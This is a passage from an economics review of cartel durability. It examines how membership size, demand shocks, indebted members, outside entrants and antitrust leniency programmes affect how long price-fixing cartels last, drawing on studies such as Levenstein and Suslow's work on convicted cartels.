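Several of the smallest cartels lasted for decades, as the theory predicts. But the southern railroads had about four times as many members as the midwestern ones and stayed together three times as long, possibly because their lines were less connected and competed less directly. The Swedish brewers' early attempts failed. According to the historian Torbjörn Lundqvist, their association had no effective way to check that members kept to the agreement. After they built a stronger organisation with salaried officials, they formed the cartel that lasted fifty years. The American beer cartel lasted nine years but had price wars in every year that researchers studied, so its long life is not evidence of success.

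### Why larger cartels seem to last as long

Levenstein and Suslow emphasise the role of trade associations. In the case studies and among modern international cartels, an industry association or a government helped to run the cartel whenever it had more than about half a dozen members. Of the 394 British industries George Symeonidis studied, only about thirty seem to have had cartels without help from an association. An association can collect figures from a hundred firms almost as easily as from ten, so it may make up for the disadvantages of having many members.

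Trade associations cannot fully explain the result for the 81 cartels, because Levenstein and Suslow's model already accounts for whether an association was active. If associations were hiding the harm done by extra members, the model's ratio for the number of members should be above 1, and it is not. However, with only 32 natural breakups, the model might miss a moderate effect.

Another explanation is that small groups of firms often do not need a cartel, because two or three producers may be able to keep prices high through tacit collusion alone. The small groups that do form cartels would then be those in markets where tacit collusion had failed and cooperation is harder than usual. A comparison of large and small cartels would therefore make small groups look less stable than they are. This explanation is plausible for industries such as chemicals, where firms sell to other firms at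 prices that competitors cannot easily see.

Larger cartels may also be easier to catch, because more people know about them. Levenstein and Suslow suggest this as a reason why cartels with many members are so common in American prosecutions. It is a weaker explanation for their long lives, because if authorities catch large cartels sooner, their recorded lives should be shorter, as in Harrington and Wei's model. Selection could lengthen the average only if authorities miss the many large cartels that collapse early and find mainly those that last. For the 81 cartels, there is little sign that size attracted the authorities, since the hazard ratio for antitrust breakup was 1.03 for each additional member and not significant.

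Symeonidis compared 71 British industries that had legal cartels with 80 that did not. Cartels were more common in more concentrated industries up to a point, after which they became less common. He thinks this is because very concentrated industries tend to have firms of unequal size, which find it harder to agree. Another possible reason is that a few dominant firms do not need an agreement. The result concerns where cartels form and is not direct evidence of how long they last, but it suggests that the effect of concentration changes direction. A single ratio that assumes a steady effect could therefore come out close to 1 even if concentration matters.

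Collusion can also affect the number of firms. High prices may keep weak producers from closing, so an industry with a durable cartel may end up with more firms than it would have had under competition. Long-lived cartels would then tend to have more members, even if extra members made agreements harder to keep.

Finally, firms that cannot sustain a cartel are less likely to start one. In the simple model, twelve equal firms need a discount factor of at least 0.92 to sustain a cartel, while two need only 0.5. If firms can tell this in advance, twelve will form a cartel only where conditions are unusually good, for example where they can see one another's prices or have an effective association. Two firms will form one in much less favourable conditions. Observed cartels with many members could then last as long as those with few, even though adding ten firms to a particular cartel would weaken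 it. To test this, researchers would need to follow cartels whose membership changed for outside reasons while the rest of the market stayed the same, and none of these studies does so.

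## Demand shocks, financially weak members and new producers

Firms write a cartel agreement for the market as they know it. Its terms can become unprofitable for at least one member if customers buy more or less than expected, a member runs short of cash, or a producer outside the agreement builds a new plant. The evidence that these changes end cartels is clearest for new producers and least clear for booms and slumps.

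### Price wars in slumps and in booms

Many writers have claimed that cartels cannot survive a recession. As demand and prices fall, each member needs revenue more urgently and becomes more willing to cheat. The historian Naomi Lamoreaux found that the tin and steel cartels both fell apart during the depression of the early 1890s.

Green and Porter's model also predicts price wars in slumps, but only when firms cannot observe the fall in demand and can mistake it for cheating. A widely reported recession should not trigger one.

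Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner reached the opposite prediction in 1986 by assuming that firms can see exactly how strong demand is. In a boom, a cheat wins an unusually large prize today and gives up only ordinary profits later. Take two equal firms whose joint monopoly profit is 2 million euros in a good year and 1 million in a bad one, with each equally likely whatever happened the year before. A firm that cheats in a good year gains an extra 1 million at once and loses an average of 0.75 million in every later year. It will stay loyal only if

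0.75 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,

which requires a discount factor of at least 0.57. In a bad year the gain from cheating is only 0.5 million, and a discount factor of 0.40 is enough. Two firms with a discount factor of 0.55 can therefore hold the monopoly price in bad years but not in good ones. To remove the temptation, they have to lower their good-year price until their joint profit is about 1.57 million.

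The example assumes that a good year tells the firms nothing about the next one, but in most economies good years tend to follow good years. John Haltiwanger and Joseph Harrington showed in 1991 that this can reverse the result. If strong demand today makes strong demand tomorrow more likely, a boom increases the future profits a cheat would lose by more than it increases the immediate gain from cheating. Cartels are then weakest when demand is falling. Robert Staiger and Frank Wolak added that price wars in slumps are most likely in industries where capacity is expensive and firms often operate at full capacity.

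In the simple model, steady growth should help a cartel because it raises the value of future profits. If profits grow at a rate g, firms stay loyal when δ(1 + g) ≥ 1 − 1/n, so with growth of 10 percent a year two firms need a discount factor of 0.45 instead of 0.50. But growth also attracts new producers, and very fast growth makes the future harder to predict. Symeonidis's British data are consistent with these opposing effects, since cartels were most common in industries with moderate growth and rarer in those that were growing or shrinking fast.

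In most of these theories the cartel survives its price wars, so the theories alone do not explain why cartels break up. Margaret Slade suggested a version in which demand shifts permanently, the members no longer know which price suits the market, and they find out through a price war. The war ends the old agreement, and what the members learn from it helps them reach the next one.

### Evidence from older cartels

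Suslow compared the durations of her 71 interwar cartel episodes with industrial production and the dates of American business cycles. Cartels broke up sooner in volatile times, whether output was unusually high or unusually low. Volatility mattered more than industry structure or how members organised themselves. But only 28 of the episodes ended before the Second World War, and much of the volatility came from a single event, the Great Depression.

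Dick used export prices to track demand for American export cartels between 1918 and 1965, and separated changes firms could have anticipated from those they could not. The cartels were more likely to fail in anticipated downturns, while unanticipated changes made no significant difference. Green and Porter's model implies the reverse, because members cannot mistake an expected downturn for cheating. Rotemberg and Saloner's model implies that collusion is harder to sustain in booms. Dick's result best fits Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, in which firms that expect demand to fall have less future profit to protect. The test is rough because he measured prices for only four broad groups of products.

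Steven Webb found that downturns did not destabilise lawful German cartels before the First World War. He thought this was because members could sell their surplus abroad at lower prices without depressing prices at home. Upturns caused more trouble because the most successful firms grew tired of the cartels' restrictions and tried to escape them. This is close to Rotemberg and Saloner's prediction. Srabana Gupta's more recent study of bid-rigging in highway construction also fits the prediction fairly closely, as it found that average bids fell when employment rose.

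Jacquemin and colleagues found that Japanese export cartels were shorter-lived where demand grew faster. Marquez found the same tendency in Griffin's older international sample, but Levenstein and Suslow report in their 2006 survey that his result was not statistically significant. They also cite a British government study of cartels from before the Second World War, which noted frequent breakdowns in industries exposed to "violent" changes in economic conditions. Makers of matches, electric lamps and quinine, which had steadier markets, sustained cartels for long periods.

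Historians who studied single industries rarely blamed the business cycle for a cartel's collapse. Among the 19 case-study industries, only the international steel cartel clearly collapsed because of a visible fall in demand. The historians may have missed some cases, since a slump can lead to a quarrel over market shares, and the quarrel then appears in the record as the cause. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that a cartel whose members cannot cope with an ordinary recession was fragile to begin with.

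### Recessions and modern cartels

In their later study of 81 convicted cartels, Levenstein and Suslow tested whether recessions, economic growth and exchange rates affected the rate of natural breakup. They used the 73 cartels with financial data on at least one member, 29 of which broke up naturally. The ranges are again 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Change | Hazard ratio, natural breakup | Range |
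|---|---|---|
| The United States is in recession that year | 2.23 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| World GDP grows one percentage point faster | 1.14 | 0.6 to 2.0 |
| The dollar's exchange rate index moves by one point | 0.96 | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| The three-month US Treasury bill rate is one percentage point higher | 0.96 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| At least one member cannot cover its interest payments | 3.41 | 1.2 to 9.9 |

Only the last ratio is clearly different from 1, and Levenstein and Suslow conclude that the business cycle had no significant effect on cartel stability. However, the ranges do not rule out an effect. The best estimate is that natural breakups were more than twice as common in American recession years, and the range includes a sixfold increase.

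Levenstein and Suslow also measured how far world GDP was above or below its long-run trend, and reported a hazard ratio of 1.00. That ratio is for a change of one billion dollars, and GDP typically differed from its trend by about 156 billion, so a ratio that rounds to 1.00 could still mean a large effect. A ratio just under 1.005, for example, would more than double the breakup rate over 156 billion dollars. The estimate is marginally statistically significant, as they say in their 2015 paper. It suggests slightly more breakups when the world economy is above trend, whereas the recession estimate suggests more when the American economy is shrinking.

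Exchange rate movements could upset an international cartel because they change members' costs and prices unequally. The makers of specialty graphite allowed for currency movements in their agreement, and once decided on an "emergency increase" of 5 to 10 percent in particular countries. Such arrangements may be why the estimate is close to 1. Another possible reason is that the researchers used an index of the dollar against many currencies, which is a poor measure of the currency movements affecting a cartel of, say, German and Japanese firms.

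The American data allow a more precise estimate for ordinary recessions. Levenstein and Suslow analysed 247 cartels convicted in the United States, excluding bid-rigging, and found no relationship between breakups and the business cycle. Their range for the effect of GDP runs from almost zero to 680, but judging by the size of the figures, this is the effect of GDP changing by 100 percent of its trend value. If GDP is 3 percent below trend, which is close to the worst year in the data, the same estimates imply a breakup rate 8 percent higher, with a range from 18 percent lower to about 40 percent higher. Ordinary recessions therefore did not double the overall breakup rate of these cartels. However, the data do not record why each cartel ended, so an increase in natural breakups could be hidden among the many cartels that prosecutors broke up.

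### Whether only a Depression is large enough

Levenstein and Suslow attribute the difference between old and modern cartels to the size of the shocks. World GDP grew by at least 0.4 percent in each of the 37 years they studied, whereas the interwar cartels went through the Great Depression, which, together with the Second World War, affected them more than anything else did. The American data support this explanation because they run from the 1950s to 2011 and cover several recessions, none as deep as the Depression.

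The size of a demand shock cannot fully explain whether a cartel survives. The Japanese export cartels operated between 1967 and 1972, when there was no depression, yet fast growth was still associated with shorter cartel lives. The German cartels Webb studied survived slumps because they had another market to sell in.

How demand is measured probably matters as much as the size of the shock. A cartel's members care about demand for their own product. World GDP is a poor guide to food manufacturers' demand for sorbate, for example, and a sharp fall in that demand may not show up in it. In the Depression, demand fell in most industries at once, so national output was a reasonable measure for each of them. Jacquemin and colleagues looked at growth in demand for the products themselves. The two modern studies did not, so their finding of no effect applies to the general economy and not to shocks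 in a single market.

Abrantes-Metz, Connor and Metz concluded in *The Determinants of Cartel Duration* that the state of the economy can affect how long a cartel lasts. Their analysis also accounted for a cartel's industry, its sales and the agency that first detected it. The results changed when they allowed for unmeasured differences between cartels, which were large.

Members can also insure themselves against swings in demand, for example with a compensation scheme. Jonathan Baker found that a government-approved industry code gave American steel producers similar protection in the 1930s. While the code was in force, they did not mistake unexpected falls in demand for cheating by other producers.

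### Members that cannot pay their interest

A firm close to bankruptcy may not survive to collect the future profits that keep members loyal in the simple model. In a cartel of three equal firms, each needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 to keep to the agreement, and a healthy firm that borrows at 10 percent has one of 0.91. If a member has a 30 percent chance of failing within the year, its discount factor falls to 0.91 × 0.7, or 0.64, and it does better to cheat now.

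Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes argued in 2000 that one weak firm can bring down a cartel because the others cannot punish a firm that is about to leave the market. The other members may also prefer to drive the weak firm out with low prices instead of sharing profits with a partner they cannot rely on.

To test this, Levenstein and Suslow collected the accounts of member firms and calculated each firm's interest coverage, which is its operating income before depreciation divided by the interest it owes. A firm with a ratio below 1 does not earn enough to cover that interest. Meghan Busse had earlier used the same measure to study price wars between airlines. For each cartel and year, Levenstein and Suslow used the lowest ratio among the members, because they reasoned that the financially weakest member has the greatest incentive to cheat.

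When the weakest member could not cover its interest, the rate of natural breakup was 3.4 times as high as otherwise. The ratio stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 in models that also included recessions, GDP and interest rates. But the weakest member was in this position in only about 4 percent of the 499 years of collusion with financial data, or roughly 20 years. If other cartels ended naturally at about 5 percent a year, the estimate implies about 18 percent for these, or only three or four breakups. Different accounts for one or two cartels could have changed the result considerably.

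Financial trouble may also be a symptom of a failing cartel. If members are already undercutting one another, profits fall, and the most indebted firm will be the first that cannot pay its interest. Yearly accounts do not show whether the undercutting or the financial trouble came first. The data also leave out private firms, which publish fewer accounts and could be financially weaker or stronger than the firms included. The result is still good evidence for the theory, because it matches the theory's main prediction and the effect is large, but the figure of 3.4 is very uncertain.

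### Why market interest rates give two answers

If impatience breaks up cartels, higher interest rates should too. Among the international cartels, however, the Treasury bill rate had no detectable effect. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that firms which respond to short-term movements in interest rates may be too short-sighted to attempt collusion at all. A more direct explanation is that, in the simple model, three equal firms can collude at any interest rate up to 50 percent a year, and the Treasury bill rate never rose above about 14 percent in the years Levenstein and Suslow studied.

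Yet Levenstein and Suslow found that the 247 American cartels broke up at a higher rate when real interest rates were higher. They calculated the real rate as the yield on ten-year government bonds minus the previous year's inflation. Each extra percentage point raised the breakup rate by about 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 15 percent. A rise in the real rate from 2 to 6 percent would raise the breakup rate by about 36 percent. Their measures of financial weakness had no significant effect.

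The two results are less contradictory than they seem. The American estimate of 1.08 falls within the range for the Treasury bill rate, 0.7 to 1.3 for each percentage point. The researchers also measured different things. The Treasury bill rate includes expected inflation, which raises a cartel's future prices as well as the interest rate, so the real rate is the better measure of patience. The American data also cover a longer period, when the real rate ranged from about −2.5 to more than 9 percent.

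The firms also differed, in that the international cartels consisted largely of multinationals with published accounts, so the researchers could see which members were in trouble. Most of the American firms were private, and many were small and sold locally. For these, the researchers relied on the accounts of listed companies in the same industry, using the level of debt that a quarter of those companies exceeded and a similar cut-off for interest coverage. These figures may be a poor guide to a local firm's finances. If high real interest rates push weak firms into difficulty, and the data don't show which firms are weak, the estimated effect of interest rates will include the effect of those difficulties. Members' own finances could then matter in both groups, with the market rate standing in for them in the American one.

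The American result may reflect the timing of prosecutions rather than impatience. Every cartel active in a given year faced the same real interest rate, so the 1,392 yearly observations contain only about fifty different values of it. American prosecutors broke up many cartels in the 1970s and 1980s, and real rates were high for part of that time. Levenstein and Suslow say that prosecutors' priorities largely determined when these cartels ended. The result therefore adds less to the case that impatience ends cartels than its statistical significance suggests.

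### Why outside producers are a growing threat

At a cartel's price, even an inefficient producer can make money. Suppose members make a product for 6 euros a kilo and sell it for 10. An outsider with costs of 8 euros would lose money under competition, but it earns 2 euros a kilo for as long as the cartel lasts. The more it sells, the more the members must cut their own output to keep the price up.

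Outside sales also make cheating more tempting. If the fringe holds a share f of the market, each of n equal members earns only (1 − f)/n of the total profit, but a cheat that undercuts everybody can win the outsiders' customers too. The discount factor that members need rises from 1 − 1/n to

1 − (1 − f)/n.

For three members, this is 0.67 with no outsiders, 0.73 if outsiders hold 20 percent of the market and 0.80 if they hold 40 percent. In the formula, the outsiders' share is fixed. If members expect that share to keep growing, their future profits are worth even less.

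Producers outside the cartel usually take time to grow, because they must notice the high price, learn to make the product, raise money and build plants. If they started with 5 percent of the market and their share grew by 30 percent a year, they would have about 19 percent after five years and 41 percent after eight. A cartel could ignore them at first and be in serious trouble by its eighth year. In sugar, the largest firm's share fell from 92 percent in 1892 to 25 percent in 1927, but in diamonds, where the first cartel lasted a century, the largest firm still had about 80 percent in 1994.

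Some evidence on timing supports the idea that the threat from entry grows as a cartel ages. Dick found that an American export cartel in its tenth year was between 28 and 48 percent more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth, but his figure covers every kind of ending. Among the 81 convicted cartels, the seven that ended because of a growing fringe lasted 6.4 years on average, compared with 8.1 years for all 81. If entry were mainly a danger to old cartels, the seven should have lasted longer than average. With so few cases, at least three of them in vitamins, the gap could easily be chance. The idea therefore depends more on reasoning and case studies than on these figures.

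New producers and substitute products did more damage in older samples, ending 26 and 41 percent of the cartels in Eckbo's two samples and contributing to the end of a third of Griffin's. Substitutes have the same effect as outside producers because customers can switch to them without waiting for a new plant to be built. Eckbo found that cartels could raise prices substantially only where demand fell little in response and customers had few short-run alternatives.

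Outsiders can also bring better technology. Levenstein and Suslow cite an argument that entry is especially common in cartelised industries because cartel members are slow to adopt innovations. Technological change ended four of the cartels Griffin studied, in rubber, zinc, sulphur and nitrate, and Monsanto's liquid methionine weakened a more recent cartel.

### Vitamin B6 and the cartel's share of the market

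The vitamin B6 cartel shows how quickly outside producers can expand once the know-how and plants exist. As Chinese exports grew, the cartel members' share of the world market fell from at most 97 percent in 1991 to at most 52 percent in 1993. Roche later told the European Commission that by the first half of 1994 the parties had recognised that Chinese imports made the agreement unworkable and had decided to end it.

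Cheating does not explain this breakup well. By the formula above, three members would have needed a discount factor of 0.68 in 1991 and 0.83 in 1993, and a firm that borrows at 10 percent would have met both thresholds. The members may have been patient enough to continue, but they gave up because by then every tonne they held back left more of the market to Chinese producers. Competition from outside can therefore end a cartel even when its members have good reason to trust one another.

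Cartels that control more of their market last longer. This relationship was statistically significant in Dick's and Marquez's studies, but not in Suslow's. Marquez also found that cartels lasted longer when a few members produced most of the cartel's output, and Abrantes-Metz and colleagues found that they lasted longer when the leading firm had at least 40 percent of the market. This could be because a large firm gains more from a high price and can sustain cuts to its own output to make smaller partners comply with the agreement.

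The relationship between market share and duration does not prove that recruiting more producers would make a particular cartel last longer. Where entry is difficult, perhaps because plants are expensive or a few firms own the raw material, a cartel will both have a large share and last a long time. The 81 modern cartels cannot be used to separate the two explanations, because nearly all of them included every major producer.

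### Attempts to shut out rivals

Difficult entry helps cartels form. Dick found that American export cartels tended to form in industries where entry was slow, and Symeonidis found cartels more often in British industries that needed a lot of capital. Entry into American salt production was easy, and although producers tried repeatedly in the nineteenth century to fix prices, limit output and reserve territories, sometimes with help from state governments, none of their arrangements lasted more than a year or two.

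Many cartels try to make entry harder. Levenstein and Suslow found direct evidence that 36 percent of the 81 cartels had taken deliberate action against outsiders. Authorities accused the makers of graphite electrodes and steel beams of keeping technical information from other firms. When an East German producer of electrical carbon entered the world market after reunification, the cartel refused to sell it graphite and undercut its prices to all its customers. The organic peroxide producers planned to buy their competitors and agreed that Akzo would take over Nobel and Enichem and Laporte would buy Aztec.

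Shipping cartels used price wars against firms that tried to enter their routes. In the 47 attempts that Fiona Scott Morton studied, the cartel sometimes accepted the newcomer and sometimes fought it, usually when it was a small firm with little money. A typical price war halved prices to the ports that the entrant served and lasted three months, though some lasted only two days and others a year. Joel Podolny and Scott Morton found that a cartel was more likely to accept an entrant whose owner had high social status.

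Other cartels turned to governments. Potash producers obtained export tariffs, and citric acid producers sought protection against cheap imports. A government can keep outsiders out at no cost to the members, who would lose money along with the entrant in a price war.

It is unclear whether cartels last longer when they act against outsiders, and the text and tables of the April 2010 version of the 81-cartel study conflict. Levenstein and Suslow write that cartels that did so were somewhat less likely to break up, but all ten hazard ratios in the tables are above 1, from 1.81 to 2.98, which means these cartels were more likely to end in a natural breakup. The tables are the safer guide, because the text matches the ratios for compensation schemes, trade associations and punishment. However, only one of the ten estimates is significant at the 5 percent level, and the range for the main one,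 2.24, runs from 0.8 to 6.1.

The ratio could be above 1 even if exclusion helps cartels last, because members have no reason to act against outsiders unless some are threatening to enter. Suppose that cartels end at a rate of 4 percent a year when no one threatens to enter, 12 percent when they face a threat and do nothing, and 8 percent when they face a threat and resist it. Resisting cuts the risk by a third, but the cartels that resist still end at twice the rate of those that faced no threat. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare cartels that resisted with cartels that faced the same threat and did not.

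Excluding a rival also gives it a reason to go to the authorities, a risk that the natural breakup rate leaves out. Members of the pre-insulated pipe cartel tried for years to stop Powerpipe, a Swedish competitor, from expanding. Powerpipe complained to the European Commission, alleging that they had lured away its key managers and interfered with its contracts.

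## Antitrust enforcement and leniency

A complaint from an excluded rival ends a cartel only if an authority acts on it. Levenstein and Suslow write that even the strictest authorities once presumed that international cartels were largely beyond their reach because of diplomacy, jurisdiction or lack of evidence. This changed after Mark Whitacre, an executive at the American company Archer Daniels Midland, helped the FBI investigate the lysine cartel, which broke up in 1995. By 2009, three years of US Department of Justice antitrust cases had led to more than 2 billion dollars in criminal fines and over 162 years of prison terms. The European Commission fined 34 firms a total of 2.27 billion euros in seven cartel cases in 2008.

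The US Department of Justice had offered a leniency programme since 1978, but its terms were unclear and about one firm a year applied. In 1993 it promised automatic immunity from fines and prison to the first cartel member to come forward before an investigation began, and applications rose to about two a month. The European Commission introduced a programme in 1996. In 2002 it made full immunity automatic for the first firm to report a cartel that the Commission was not yet investigating, and let firms that confessed later apply for smaller reductions in their fines.

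### What a confession is worth

A member that leaves a cartel has to consider L, the penalty it expects to pay after leaving. A member that stays also risks a penalty, and Levenstein and Suslow include it in their study of American cartels. If the authorities expose the cartel with probability θ and then impose a penalty Ω on each loyal member, staying in is at least as good as leaving when

Π/n × 1/(1 − δ) − θΩ ≥ Π − L.

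Leniency lowers L for a member that confesses. It also raises θ, the chance of exposure, for those that stay, because any of their partners might confess. Suppose a cartel has three members and Ω equals Π, one year of the whole cartel's profit. Without leniency, a member that leaves quietly is about as likely to be fined as one that stays, so the two penalties cancel and the members need a discount factor of 0.67 to keep the cartel going, as in the simple model. If the authorities then waive the fine for the first member to confess, and the chance of exposure rises from 15 to 30 percent, the members need a discount factor of 0.74.

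A firm that borrows at 10 percent a year has a discount factor of 0.91 and would still stay in the cartel. On these figures, leniency breaks up only cartels that were already close to failing. Grinberg, Marx and Samkharadze take a different approach and reach a similar view, that an offer of amnesty may work better on cartels that struggle to monitor their members than on highly profitable ones. *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion* (Emons, 2020) models firms that choose how much to collude, knowing that more collusion raises both profits and the risk of discovery. If the firms are patient enough, leniency has no effect in this model and may even increase collusion.

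Leniency can still end a profitable cartel if its members stop trusting one another. Suppose the same three firms have a discount factor of 0.9, so staying in a cartel that lasts is worth 3.33Π to each. A member that cheats and confesses first earns Π and pays no penalty. A member that stays loyal while a partner cheats and confesses earns nothing and pays the penalty. If the penalty equals Π, a firm should confess once it thinks the chance that a partner will confess this year exceeds 54 percent. If the penalty is three times as large, the threshold falls to 37 percent. Heavier fines therefore make leniency more effective, because a firm will confess at a lower level of suspicion.

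### How partial leniency can help a cartel

The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo has shown that partial leniency can make collusion easier and more profitable. Levenstein and Suslow cite this result as a reason why a programme that reduces penalties without removing them might make cartels last longer.

Lower expected fines are one way this could happen. If every member can get a third off its fine by cooperating after a raid, firms that start a cartel will expect to pay less when it fails.

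Partial leniency could also give cartel members a new way to punish cheats. Suppose each member would owe a fine of 1 million euros, and the authorities have a 15 percent chance of finding the cartel without a confession. Without leniency, a member that discovers a partner cheating cannot credibly threaten to report the cartel, because reporting would cost it 1 million euros and staying silent costs an expected 150,000. With a 90 percent discount, reporting costs 100,000, so the threat is credible and the partner has more to lose by cheating. But the partner could also cheat and report the cartel first, paying 100,000 instead of an expected 150,000. The discount can therefore strengthen or weaken a cartel, depending on whether a cheat can reach the authorities before its partners do. This favours giving full immunity to the first firm to report and little or nothing to the others.

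### The rise in breakups after 1995

Levenstein and Suslow estimated the effect of tougher enforcement on their 81 international cartels by comparing the years after 1995 with the years up to 1995. Among cartels with the same measured features, the rate of antitrust breakup was 4.36 times as high in the later years (95 percent range 2.0 to 9.4), and the rate of natural breakup was 4.17 times as high (1.7 to 10). They conclude that the probability of breakup from any cause increased significantly.

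About 41 percent of the cartels' 654 years of operation came after 1995. If the ratios applied evenly, antitrust breakups would have risen from about 3 percent of active cartels a year to about 14 percent, and natural breakups from about 2 percent to about 9 percent.

The ratio for natural breakups is less stable than the antitrust ratio. It falls to 2.06, which is not clearly different from 1, when the model includes industry concentration, which removes 24 cartels from the sample. In the models that include members' finances or economic conditions, it lies between 2.2 and 3.0. Some of the increase comes from counting confessions as natural breakups. Confessions make up just over half of these breakups, and firms had much less reason to confess before the authorities offered immunity.

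The new American leniency policy, the first European one, the lysine case and prosecutors' shift towards international cartels all came within about three years, so a variable that only separates the years before and after a date cannot show which of them mattered. The comparison also assumes that the effect was the same in 1996 as in 2006.

The way cartels entered the data probably also makes both ratios too high. Every cartel in the set was still operating in 1990 or later, so none could have ended in the 1970s or 1980s. Yet their years of operation in those decades count as years in which they might have ended. If half the years of collusion up to 1995 came before 1990, a breakup rate that never changed would appear to double after 1995. Every cartel in the set had also broken up by 2007, so a cartel that formed in 2000 and was still hidden when the researchers collected their data is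 missing, along with all the years it survived. Prosecutions did rise, but a fourfold increase in the risk to each cartel is probably an overestimate.

### Which cartels the authorities broke up

Some cartel features were associated with a higher or lower rate of antitrust breakup. The ranges are again 95 percent confidence intervals. The last column shows the ratios adjusted for industry concentration, for the 57 cartels with data on it.

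| Feature | Hazard ratio, antitrust breakup | Range | With concentration included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active trade association | 2.52 | 1.3 to 5.0 | 2.16 |
| Each additional member | 1.03 | 0.98 to 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Actual punishment | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Division of the market | 0.23 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.20 |

Dividing the market has the largest effect on how often the authorities break up cartels. Eighty percent of the cartels divided their markets. If they also account for 80 percent of the years of collusion, the authorities broke up about 4 or 5 percent of them a year, compared with nearly 20 percent of the others. A plausible reason is that a buyer sees nothing suspicious when its usual supplier keeps its territory, but may complain when rival bids rise together. Cartels ended by customer complaints lasted only four years on average.

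The punishment result is weaker. It loses statistical significance in the smaller sample, and the ratio rises to 0.58 when the model also includes customer concentration. The ratio may also be too low, because long-lived cartels had more time to punish someone. The trade association ratio stays above 2 in all three versions of the model.

Industry concentration and the concentration of customers had no clear effect on antitrust breakups either.

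All 81 cartels were eventually convicted, so the ratios show which convicted cartels the authorities broke up sooner, but not which features help a cartel escape altogether. If dividing the market hides some cartels permanently, it gives more protection than the 0.23 ratio suggests.

### Why tougher enforcement can make caught cartels look longer-lived

Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang modelled how a population of cartels responds to a change in policy. In their model, the reward for cheating differs between industries, and each industry's profits vary over time. A cartel collapses when profits are so high that cheating becomes worthwhile. When the authorities become better at detecting cartels, collusion is worth less in every industry, and the industries where it was barely worthwhile give it up at once. Those cartels tended to be short-lived, and the ones that remain are more stable,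 so the average life of the cartels that authorities catch rises at first, even though the policy is working. The average falls later, as the surviving cartels face a higher risk each year.

In the made-up population of fragile and sturdy cartels, the authorities detected cartels at a rate of 0.1 a year, and convicted cartels lasted 5.7 years on average. Suppose the detection rate doubles to 0.2, which is enough to end all the fragile cartels and prevent new ones.

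| | Average life of convicted cartels (years) |
|---|---|
| Before the change | 5.7 |
| Immediately after | 6.7 |
| Five years after | 5.9 |
| In the long run | 4.0 |

Average cartel duration stays above its old level for almost six years after enforcement becomes tougher. A researcher who compared the five years before the change with the five years after it would conclude that tougher enforcement had made cartels last longer, even though half of all attempts at collusion had disappeared.

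Levenstein and Suslow's descriptive figures fit the first part of the prediction. Cartels that broke up after 1998 had lasted longer than those that broke up between 1995 and 1998, as expected if the weakest broke up first. But Levenstein and Suslow acknowledge that this was not a formal test. The pattern could also arise if many of the cartels began at about the same time, because those that ended later would then have lasted longer whatever the authorities did.

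### Studies of leniency

Five studies estimate how leniency affected cartels in the United States and Europe. Miller (2009) counted the cartels that American prosecutors uncovered. Brenner (2009) and De (2010) studied cartels that the European Commission convicted. Zhou combined European and American cases, and Levenstein and Suslow used their long American series.

| Study | Cartels | How the study separates the effect of leniency | Result |
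|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 222 American indictments, 1985–2005 | Number of discoveries before and after 1993 | More detection, fewer new cartels |
| Brenner | European Commission cases | Treats a programme's first three years as the short run | No support for Harrington and Chang |
| De | European Commission cases | One effect for all years | No support for Harrington and Chang |
| Zhou | 126 European cartels, 1985–2011, and American cases, 1985–2005 | Cartels that began before a programme and those that began after it | Discovered cartels lasted longer at first, then less long |
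| Levenstein and Suslow | 247 American cartels prosecuted 1961–2013 | Breakup rate before and after 1993 | No change in breakups, weak sign of fewer new cartels |

Miller infers the effects of leniency from how the number of cartel discoveries changes over time. If leniency helps the authorities detect cartels, discoveries should jump when the programme starts. If it also deters firms from colluding, discoveries should later fall below their old level because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller observed this pattern and estimated that the 1993 policy raised the detection rate by 62 percent and cut the rate at which cartels form by 59 percent.

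These are the most favourable figures for leniency, but they depend on the assumption that nothing else changed the number of cases. Levenstein and Suslow point out that American prosecutors broke up many local cartels of small firms in the 1970s and 1980s, for example in highway construction, and turned to large multinationals after 1993. A fall in the number of cases could therefore mean that prosecutors were spending their time on bigger cases and leaving local cartels alone.

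Brenner and De did not find the early rise in average cartel duration that Harrington and Chang predict. Zhou argues that Brenner's and De's methods could not have separated short-run from long-run effects. De estimated a single effect, in which an early rise and a later fall would cancel out, and Brenner defined the short run as three years without a theoretical reason. The first European leniency programme may also have had little effect, since immunity did not become automatic until 2002. Zhou and Miller both think guaranteed immunity for the first firm to come forward is an important part of an effective programme.

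Zhou instead divided cartels by their starting date. In theory, a programme's short-run effect can appear only in cartels that already existed when it began, and its long-run effect only in those that formed later. After the European reform of 2002, discovered cartels that had begun before it were less likely to have broken up at any given age, as the theory predicts. The change was large and statistically significant.

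Average durations would follow the same pattern even if a leniency programme had no effect, which weakens the test. Long cartels are more likely than short ones to be in progress on any given day. If the breakup rate is constant, the cartels in progress when a programme starts will last twice as long on average as cartels in general. Cartels that form after the start and are caught within the programme's first ten years cannot have lasted more than ten years. Zhou estimated yearly breakup rates, which should remove much of the first distortion, but no method can add the cartels that formed after 2002 and were still hidden in 2011. Only five of the European cartels formed after the reform, so the evidence for the long-run fall in duration comes almost entirely from 40 American cartels.

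Levenstein and Suslow, whose American study covers the longest period, found a hazard ratio of 1.08 for the years since 1993, with a range of 0.78 to 1.50. At that ratio, a breakup rate of 12 percent a year would rise to 13 percent, though the data are consistent with anything from about 9 to 18 percent. At least one published summary attributes more breakups to the amnesty policy, but Levenstein and Suslow report no significant effect in either their working paper or the abstract of their journal article.

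This seems to contradict the fourfold increase that the same researchers found for international cartels. But American authorities had been prosecuting domestic cartels for decades without much help from leniency, while they had hardly touched international cartels before 1991, so the risk for international cartels rose from almost nothing. The American study also uses one variable for all the years since 1993, which would average out the opposite short-run and long-run effects that Harrington and Chang describe. And the data do not record why cartels broke up, so a rise in confessions could have replaced other kinds of breakup.

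The same study found weak evidence of deterrence. In industries and years with at least one new convicted cartel, about 1.65 formed on average, and the estimate for the years since 1993 is 0.31 lower, with a range from 0.65 lower to 0.03 higher. Because the sample leaves out industries and years with no new convicted cartels, the estimate misses any industry that stopped colluding altogether. On the other hand, cartels that began in the 2000s have had less time to get caught, which would make formation appear to fall even if it had not.

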